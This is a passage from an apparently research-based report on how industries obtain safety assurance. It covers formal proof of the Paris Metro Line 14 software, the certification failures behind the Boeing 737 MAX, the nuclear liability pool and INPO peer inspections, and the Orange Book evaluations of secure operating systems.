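3. The tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that someone or something must prove. One is that if the rule holds before the train sets off, it still holds afterwards. If an engineer had forgotten to require closed doors, this statement would be false and the proof would fail.
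4. The engineers replace abstract quantities with ones that a computer can store. The computer might judge speed by counting pulses from a sensor on a wheel, so the refined operation opens the doors only if pulses = 0. The engineers state how the two quantities are related (pulses = 0 ⇒ speed = 0) and prove that the refined version never opens the doors when the original would have kept them closed.
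5. Once the description contains only simple instructions, another tool translates it into Ada, an ordinary programming language.

Every proof here depends on the relation in step 4. If the wheels lock and the train slides, the sensor sends no pulses while the train is still moving, so the doors can open even though the program matches its specification.

### Line 14 in numbers

Only the safety-critical third of the software went through this process. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) gives figures for Line 14 and for a later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport.

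| | Line 14 (1998) | Roissy shuttle (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Human effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

Bonvoisin, who headed a safety division at RATP, gives 150,000 lines of Ada for Line 14.

On Line 14, the tool proved nearly 92% of the obligations automatically, and people dealt with the other 2,250 or so in about seven months of work. The shuttle had over 50% more obligations but took less human effort. But these figures leave out most of the cost, which included writing the 115,000 lines of B and checking the process and its documents. Lecomte recalls that RATP needed about as many people for the checking as the contractor needed to write the software.

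Neither project tested individual functions. Engineers tested each system only as a whole, and both passed. On Line 14, they found no bugs in the proved software after finishing the proofs, either in testing or in service, and it was still at version 1.0 in 2009. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software was still running after 25 years. Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which sells the B tool, but the company's account of the early years agrees with that of Woodcock and colleagues.

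Proved software has failed elsewhere. Lecomte mentions an automatic metro pilot that could not stop a train at a platform because the specification was wrong. Engineers write requirements in ordinary language first, and two or three lines of railway jargon can become a full page of mathematics. Only a specialist can judge whether the mathematics matches the original wording, and specialists make mistakes. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), the French authorities call a system "certified" if it conforms to its specification and "qualified" if it also works.

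### What the railway standard recommends

EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, grades systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the acceptable chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a billion per hour. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, notes that the standard "highly recommends" formal methods at these two levels. A supplier can use something else but has to justify its choice. EN 50128's replacement, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.

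Approval became more demanding after Line 14 opened. Since 2002, French law has required an independent assessor to examine the safety evidence for urban railways, including lines already in service. RATP still makes its own assessment, separate from the supplier's and the official assessor's. Since 2010 it has done this partly by building a mathematical model from a supplier's finished code and trying to prove that the model is safe. Bonvoisin reports that this reveals unsafe scenarios nobody expected.

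### Why railways took up proof sooner

By 2009 Siemens and Alstom, which together had about 80% of the world metro market, said they developed most of their safety-critical software with the B formal method. Aircraft makers needed approval just as much, but most kept relying on tests. One reason is that companies produce the kind of evidence their standards give credit for. A railway supplier that used B and an approved translator could skip unit tests altogether, while an aircraft maker had to negotiate for permission to do so until 2011.

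A smaller RATP project shows how much this credit matters. Lecomte's team used B to design a controller for platform doors on Line 13, but the controller's manufacturer required engineers to enter the program by hand through a graphical interface. Because no approved tool had translated the proved model into code, the team also had to write and run tests.

But EN 50128 can't be why the practice began, because its first edition came out in 2001, three years after Line 14 opened. RATP asked for proof because it had seen proof find dangerous errors in SACEM and expected to run the trains for decades. It also paid for a tool that its suppliers could reuse. Airlines have never done anything similar for flight software. RATP's money, like the public funding behind other well-known verified programs, paid for work that a single supplier had little reason to fund alone.

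The engineering is also easier for railways than for aircraft. A train moves along a fixed track, and in most emergencies the safe response is to stop. Much of the software makes yes-or-no decisions about signals, doors and sections of track. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe response, and its controls depend on continuous calculations that are harder to specify and prove correct.

Cost probably played a part, but the evidence is poor. Lecomte says that, with better tools, Siemens could build proved software for about the price of ordinary software. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 54 projects that used formal methods, though their sample favoured enthusiasts. In 92% of the projects, participants thought that quality had improved, but only 10% could say anything about the effect on cost, and slightly more of those reported an increase than a decrease. Huisman, Gurov and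 Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to put numbers on the costs and benefits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The model had passed type certification, and in both crashes the software did what Boeing had designed it to do.

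The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

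Boeing made the main error before any software standard applied, when it rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. More proof or testing of the code against its requirements would not have helped. Moy and Ledinot had warned in 2013 that the errors in aircraft already flying tend to be in the requirements.

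Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It had told airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about how far MCAS could act. The group, which set the training rules, left MCAS out of its report, and many pilots first heard of the system after the Indonesian crash.

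Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees make some findings on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to make them all. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. They answered to the FAA for their findings, but Boeing paid their salaries, much as companies pay their own auditors. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing.

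### The price of the crashes

Within days of the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the MAX. American airlines could not fly it again until November 2020, 20 months later. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18bn, mostly for compensating airlines and building aircraft more slowly.

The criminal penalties were far smaller. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5bn to avoid prosecution for fraud, but only $243.6m was a fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted the only person charged. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then negotiated a $1.1bn settlement that required no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the prosecutors' request, although he disagreed with them (Wicho, 2025,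 *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

Civil cases have outlasted the criminal one. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third federal jury trial over what Boeing owes the family of a UN worker who died in the Ethiopian crash. An appeals court ruled that investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems had not met the conditions for suing as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. Boeing is also in arbitration over how much of the Ethiopian loss its insurance covers, according to Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row*.

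The grounding cost Boeing more than seventy times as much as the 2021 fine. Losing permission to operate is a severe penalty, but the prospect of it did not make Boeing careful enough. A company that underestimates the chance of a crash will also underestimate the chance of a grounding. But the saving from cheaper training was certain and immediate.

### Licensing or delegation?

One reading of the MAX case is that licensing works but the FAA had delegated too much of it to Boeing. Boeing employees judged the company's assumptions about pilots, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. When the FAA's own pilots tried the revised software in a simulator in June 2019, they found another fault that could push the nose down, and Boeing had to redesign part of the system. Congress took this view in 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating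 safety assessments of new airliners until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would behave.

The other reading is that licensing itself failed, because the FAA made serious mistakes in work that it had not delegated. Boeing misled the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On this view, an authority that depends on the manufacturer for information will make bad decisions even if it delegates none of them.

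The evidence better supports the first reading on the design of MCAS, and the second on training and the months between the crashes. Ending delegation would have solved only part of the problem and would have required far more FAA engineers. Buyers can also help. RATP has its own experts and a long-term interest in safety, and it checks its suppliers' work even when an official assessor has already done so. Buyers of the MAX, by contrast, pushed to save money on training.

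The FAA still delegates some certification work to manufacturers. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificate for each new MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA staff alternating weeks.

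## Nuclear power: insurers and fellow operators as inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects every American nuclear power plant. Since 1979 the plants' owners have also paid for inspections that no law requires. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the owners fund and govern, sends engineers from other companies into each plant and grades what they find. The owners had some reason to watch one another because of the law on who pays for a nuclear accident, and they had a stronger reason after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

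### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Trout writes that electricity companies largely stayed out of nuclear power at first because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, the Act capped damages from an accident at $560m. Builders had to carry some private insurance, and the government promised to cover the rest up to the cap.

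Under the current version, which runs until 2065, the industry's money has taken the place of the government's. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* gives these figures for large reactors:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies | $500m |
| Shared pool | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158m per reactor | $15.0bn |
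| Surcharge, if a court finds that damages may exceed the first two layers | The same owners, up to $7.9m per reactor | $0.75bn |
| Limit on total liability | | $16.3bn |

Owners pay nothing into the shared pool until an accident uses up the private insurance. They then pay an equal share of the remaining damages for each reactor they own, up to a limit (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the operator is liable even if a supplier caused the accident. If damages exceed the limit, Congress decides whether to provide more relief.

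Suppose an accident does $10bn of harm to the public. Insurers pay the first $500m, and reactor owners split the other $9.5bn, paying $100m per reactor. If the company that had the accident owns one reactor, it pays 1% of the total and the other owners pay 94%. Under the cost rule at the start of this report, a company that considered only these payments would spend very little on preventing accidents.

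The insurers can correct some of this moral hazard. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the surcharges correlate with the NRC's findings and with INPO's safety index, so the insurers seem able to tell good plants from bad ones. But the sums are small. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site at about $1.5m in 2025. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) gives typical wholesale prices of $50–60 per megawatt-hour and running costs of about $15. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn enough after running costs to cover the premium in less than two days.

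### Is the cap a subsidy?

Economists often treat the limit on liability as a hidden subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against damage above it. In *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst models regulators, operators, insurers and consumers together to study the size and effects of such subsidies. The size depends heavily on the chance of a disaster. If an accident would do $100bn of harm beyond the limit, the subsidy would be worth $100,000 a year to each reactor at an annual chance of one in a million per reactor, and $10m at one in 10,000.

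Defenders of the Act can reply that without it, small operators would be unable to pay large damages, which could leave victims with far less than $16.3bn. The pool does solve this problem for the victims of all but the worst accidents. But the Act also gives operators less reason to be careful than ordinary liability would. A company with $5bn in assets could lose all of them under ordinary liability, while under the Act it owes at most about $166m for each reactor it owns.

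### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, and the insurers eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. They had $140m available, so the other operators never had to pay into the pool. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1bn. The NRC later required every site to carry at least $1.06bn of cleanup insurance, because it feared that operators might be unable to afford the work.

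The rest of the industry suffered mainly from the public's reaction. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied nuclear power in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry and concluded that this reaction had kept nuclear power from expanding in the United States for more than three decades.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the industry changed. Safety practices before the accident were appalling, and each company took little interest in how the others ran their plants. The book's title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". A company could run its own plant perfectly and still lose the business because of an accident at someone else's. Spending more on its own safety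 would not prevent that, so it had a reason to pay for inspections of other companies' plants. McCarthy's warning held after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, when several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power.

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the companies founded INPO in December 1979. The public's reaction to the accident threatened every plant they owned. Reddy argues that the shared insurance pool was part of their motive, and it may have been, although the accident had cost them nothing through the pool.

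### How INPO inspects a plant

The National Commission described the system as it stood in 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other companies who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at training, maintenance and management. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim only for compliance.

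INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO's president revealed the grades to the chief executives once a year in a private room. The head of any company with a grade of 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method management by embarrassment. The companies with the best plants were congratulated at a dinner afterwards.

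At first, INPO sent its written reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording tactful and restrained, because chief executives worried about what the reports could do to them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said this made discussions more open.

The inspectors also had to know as much as the people they inspected. INPO matched industry salaries, which government agencies often can't do. Its budget for 2010 was $99m, or a little under $1m per reactor.

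INPO took time to establish its influence. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. More inspections, stern letters and a private meeting with the chief executive achieved little. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top managers lost their jobs. People in the industry remember Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO showed its power, though INPO needed more than three years and the help of a regulator that could close the plant.

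### The insurer behind the inspectors

The companies' own insurer gives INPO more leverage. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers damage to plants, decontamination and interruptions to power production. If one member has an expensive accident, the others bear much of the cost. The credit rating agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), said NEIL insures essentially all American nuclear utility property.

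NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with better INPO grades. In 2010 its staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies. By 2025, according to INPO's part of the NRC report, NEIL's members had instructed INPO to give NEIL the evaluation reports themselves.

The threat of losing insurance probably influences operators more than the discount, for which neither INPO nor the National Commission gives a figure. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and by 2010 no company had tried the second option. The NRC requires operators to insure their sites, and only NEIL sells the cover. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but a company that left could lose its insurance and then its permission to operate.

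### Did the plants get safer?

American reactors became more reliable. A plant's capacity factor is its output as a share of what it would produce if it ran at full power all year. Taylor and Wolak report that the average for American reactors rose from under 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010, and INPO now puts the median above 93%. Higher capacity factors are weak evidence of safety on their own, because an operator can also raise output by putting off maintenance.

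Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure, since they often begin with a fault or a mistake. Paul David, Roldan Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found in 1996 that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. The National Commission reported far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. But INPO acknowledges that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

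Meltdowns are too rare to track in this way, but insurance premiums offer a rough comparison. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core, which was about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000, but a 1992 review of accident data found that the insurers were closer. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another accident of this kind, while the insurers' rate would imply about ten. The risk has almost certainly fallen, though this record is too short to distinguish a rate of one in 3,000 from one in 20,000.

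### Was it INPO?

Every licensed company has belonged to INPO from the start, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Several other changes could explain at least part of the improvement.

One is experience, since plants had fewer unplanned outages as they got older, even before 1979. But David and colleagues found that the decline sped up after the accident, which ordinary learning would not explain.

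Federal regulation is harder to rule out. The NRC tightened its rules and enforcement after Three Mile Island, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. It also began grading operators, and after a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985 it started a watch list of troubled reactors. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, attributes the gains partly to the NRC's later decision to concentrate on the equipment that matters most for safety. INPO and the NRC worked on the same plants in the same years, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

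Economists have better evidence on electricity markets. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at the plants that were sold with changes at those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman's summary for general readers says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Output rose too. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that found the sold plants used dramatically more of their capacity.

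A likely reason is that a plant selling at market prices earns nothing while it is shut. At the prices above, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $1m a day. A regulated utility could usually recover its reasonable costs from customers whether the plant ran well or badly. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections can't explain the difference. But the sales came too late to explain the improvement in the 1980s.

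Market prices can also give operators a reason to take risks. Taylor and Wolak point out that the price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3m an hour, so a manager who sees a worrying instrument reading has a strong incentive to wait until the evening to investigate. Hausman's results suggest that this incentive has not outweighed the benefits of market pricing so far, perhaps because such prices are rare.

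Mergers and management contracts also helped by putting experienced operators in charge of more plants. The number of companies running reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit for the improvement in the 1980s, when the worst plants improved most and the markets had not yet changed, but no one can say how much.

### Secrecy and capture

INPO doesn't publish its grades, so people who live near a plant don't know whether it got a 1 or a 4. INPO also expects its members to avoid using its documents in lawsuits. It defends this secrecy by arguing that plant staff speak frankly only when they trust inspectors to keep what they say private. The early reports support this, although they show only that reports were less candid when the whole industry could read them. INPO could perhaps publish the grades and keep the reports private. That would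 put pressure on poor performers from outside the industry, but it might make inspectors reluctant to give low grades.

INPO's inspectors also work for the companies they inspect. The founders considered a board of outsiders but chose industry executives because they feared that companies would not accept outsiders' authority. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. It has also accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

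A private inspector may also encourage the public one to do less. Taylor and Wolak note that some commentators think the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO. For instance, the NRC accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes and says that this reduces its own inspections. In 1996, the Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* reported that the NRC had yet to verify 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made. In its review of 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists found that serious incidents still often began with problems that operators had known about and failed to fix.

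The most worrying case is the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had caught it. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection that would have found the damage. In 2004, Congress's audit office told the NRC to deal with the problems behind the incident "more aggressively".

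### Why it worked for nuclear power

INPO had few companies to persuade. It has 22 members today, so their chief executives can all meet in one room, where a bad grade is hard to ignore. The National Commission doubted that the oil industry could easily copy this, because the industry has many more companies, ranging from large multinationals to small independent drillers.

Each company's reputation also depended on the others', because the public could do without nuclear power. Electricity from coal or gas works just as well, so governments could close every reactor after one bad accident. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments regard as essential, so a banker can expect the industry to survive a rival's collapse.

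When INPO began, most of its members were local monopolies whose prices the state regulated. They could lend each other engineers and tell each other about their mistakes without losing sales, and none could win a market by starting up a reactor before its rivals. Oil companies, by contrast, worried that inspectors from other firms would learn their technical secrets, and that cooperating on safety might lead to antitrust claims.

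Finally, the insurers could judge what they were insuring. Reactors stay in one place, use a small number of designs and run for decades, so an inspector can return every two years and see whether the owner has fixed the problems found on the last visit. An offshore drilling rig, by contrast, may work in a different place and different geology each year.

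## Secure operating systems and commercial software: buyers who would not pay

Electricity companies paid for nuclear inspections because an accident at one plant threatened them all. Computer makers in the 1980s invested in assurance because the US Defense Department told them it needed secure operating systems and published a scale for grading them. Several companies built systems for the top of the scale, but hardly anyone bought them. The military itself mostly chose cheaper systems with much weaker assurance.

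### What the military wanted

In the 1960s the American armed forces began to replace computers that ran one job at a time in a locked vault with machines that many people used at once. This caused trouble when only some users had security clearance. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's airlift command, which mostly flew unclassified cargo but occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. It wanted one computer for both. In 1972 a panel of experts estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing $100m a year.

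Military researchers settled on a scheme that gives every program and every file a level, such as Unclassified or Secret, and enforces two rules:

- A program can't read a file above its own level.
- A program can't write to a file below its own level.

Suppose an officer with Secret clearance installs a game that a spy wrote. While she plays, the game tries to copy her secret files into an unclassified file that the spy can open. On an ordinary computer this works, because the game can do anything the officer can. Under the two rules, the game can read the secret files but can't write to the unclassified one. Researchers call these controls mandatory because users can't switch them off.

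A program can still leak information indirectly. The game could fill the disk to signal a 1 and clear it to signal a 0, while an unclassified program watched how much space was free. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, explains that buyers could easily check whether a system had mandatory controls but could not tell whether it had leaks like this one. The Defense Department therefore set up a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate commercial systems. In August 1983 the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover.

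| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security levels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A security-critical core small enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
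| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the security rules | 4 |

The counts are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of new versions. A1 required proof only about the design. Early drafts had a higher class, A2, for systems whose proofs extended to the program code, but the final version mentioned this only as a future possibility.

### Why vendors stayed near the bottom

The Orange Book expected vendors to get their existing products through C2, quickly add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build new systems for the higher classes. Staff at the centre called B1 "training wheels". They thought businesses as well as the military would want mandatory controls. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or higher.

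Even the lower classes were harder to reach than vendors had expected. An early draft had listed real products as examples of each class, but the final version omitted them, so evaluators had to rely on the wording alone. The draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received a C1, apparently because it did not stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that fixing this would slow the system down too much.

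The Orange Book was fairly clear about leftover data but vague about much else. For example, C2 required controls on access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators argued over whether these included the channels that running programs use to exchange messages. The written requirements for design documents were minimal for C2 and B1 systems, but evaluators demanded detailed ones, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers didn't use. A 1988 entry in an online forum for such disputes defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner ran secure-systems work at a vendor in these years, so this account is partly a vendor's view, though it draws on the forum's records.

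Mandatory controls were also a nuisance. Under the second rule, someone working at the Secret level can't answer an unclassified email. In a naval experiment, a message system built on these rules was almost unusable. Practical systems had to exempt some programs, and each exemption weakened the guarantee. Most businesses had no security clearances to enforce, and banks worried more about people altering records than about people reading them.

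In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92", and the number of completed evaluations grew from 20 at the end of 1990 to 76 by 1998. But most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies could comply by buying what they would have bought anyway. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

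The rule may have done some good, since the features that C2 required are now common. Lipner is unsure whether vendors would have added them without it. The international scheme that replaced the Orange Book in 1999 did no better. By then independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

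### Digital cancels a working system

In 1981 Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, began planning an A1 operating system for its VAX computers. It had a prototype running by 1984, and customers began successful tests of the full system in late 1989. Digital cancelled the system in 1990, before it had an A1 rating, because Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that too few customers would buy it.

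By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office. The system also let many people share one large computer, but customers were moving to individual workstations. Digital could have fixed these problems but didn't expect sales to cover the cost. Export controls would have made the system hard to sell even to close allies.

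Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. The company sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even on it. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would make the market at most 5% larger than a B3 rating would, so the company did no more formal work.

These problems reinforced one another. Proof and evaluation took years, so secure systems were out of date when they reached the market. Few customers bought them, so each sale had to cover a larger share of the development cost. Agencies asked for strong security in their requests for bids, then waived the requirement when they could get something cheaper and newer. The Paris metro operator, by contrast, asked for proof, helped pay for the tools and bought the result.

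People still disagree about whether the buyers chose badly. Karger and Schell argue in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Multics, an operating system from the 1970s that later reached B2, was more secure than the systems on sale in 2002. Schell had led the Air Force's early research and helped run the NSA's centre. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, now regards mandatory security as a dead end. Both views could be right, since a system can resist attack well and still be too awkward for most people's work.

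### What proof cost and what it found

Companies rarely publish the cost of high assurance. Some of the best records come from LOCK, an operating system that the government commissioned from Honeywell in 1987 to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. Government contractors had to log their hours by task. Smith, who worked at Secure Computing, the company Honeywell later formed by spinning off the LOCK team, used the logs to compare the cost of formal assurance with the flaws it found.

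The project had cost about $23m by 1992. Engineers spent 64,448 hours writing the security-critical software and another 37,581 hours on formal assurance, an increase of 58%. Across all the project's software, high assurance added 26%, including some extra work on encryption.

| Activity | Share of assurance effort | Share of flaws found in the multi-level security mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Writing system specifications | 19% | 21% |
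| Writing formal specifications | 27% | 25% |
| Matching specifications to code | 12% | 18% |
| Proof | 8% | 25% |
| Integration and testing | 34% | 11% |

Formal specification, matching and proof together found 68% of the flaws and took 47% of the effort. Proof found many flaws for the effort it took, but nobody can prove a design correct without first writing the formal specification. The figures also understate the value of testing, because LOCK began as a research project that gave proof priority. When engineers later tested the same mechanisms more systematically, they found many further flaws.

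Over the next two years the company spent about $9m turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between secret and unclassified military networks. In one 90-day period its staff found about 205 flaws, of which only 24, or 12%, were in multi-level security. According to Smith's abstract, formal assurance could have detected 14% of the flaws. The assurance team found 39 flaws of all kinds, or 19% of the total, with between a third and a half of the effort spent on testing.

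The share was low because a proof covers only what the specification models. LOCK's formal specification covered which data could flow to which users but did not require the system to stay running, so a design that crashed every hour could have passed every proof. LOCK was too unreliable for serious use, and about half of the work on the Mail Guard went into reliability and speed. After hundreds of tests, the Mail Guard could run for weeks under load, and the military installed it around the world.

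The Mail Guard also had to break the rule that the engineers had proved the system enforced. It sent messages from a secret network to an unclassified one, once the sender had checked that they contained nothing secret. The second rule forbids this, so the engineers exempted the mail software. For the first release, they had proved only that the system kept the levels apart except where the mail software bypassed the controls. In later releases, they specified how the guard itself should behave, which made the proofs relevant again.

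LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation because Secure Computing, a small company, couldn't risk evaluators asking for expensive revisions. Instead, it gave its specifications and proofs directly to customers, who relied on them and on independent tests, rather than a certificate, when they approved the Mail Guard for use.

### Why ordinary software comes with so little assurance

Few commercial buyers asked for anything like LOCK, and the law gave sellers little reason to offer it. Hillman and Barakat found that sellers routinely disclaim promises of quality in the licence. Many licences also limit damages to roughly what the customer paid. A customer could try suing for negligence, which doesn't depend on a promise in the contract. But American courts generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely economic losses, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. They expect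 businesses to divide such risks in the contract, which the seller usually writes.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the worldwide cost at tens of billions of dollars. Delta Air Lines said it lost $500m. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to less than $10m, or under 2% of that loss. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed it to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which might let it recover more than the limit.

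Buyers who would pay for better software have trouble recognising it. Suppose two companies sell payroll programs with the same features, and one has spent an extra $5m on assurance. The programs look identical in a demonstration, and both companies claim theirs is secure. Customers won't pay more for a difference they can't see, so the careful company can't recover its $5m. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, where owners of good cars may refuse to sell because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. An Orange Book rating could have helped buyers compare the security of operating systems, but few buyers cared about the difference between C2 and B3.

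Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the software. Criminals take over insecure computers, often without their owners noticing, and use them to attack other people's computers.

Patches weaken the incentive further. Intel proved its arithmetic circuits correct partly because it could not repair a chip after selling it. A software company can send a correction to every customer overnight, so it may make more money by releasing a program early and fixing the bugs that customers report. Customers bear much of the cost, because they have to test and install each patch and clean up after any attack that comes before it, and the patch can't retrieve stolen data.

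### Insurers who charged by size

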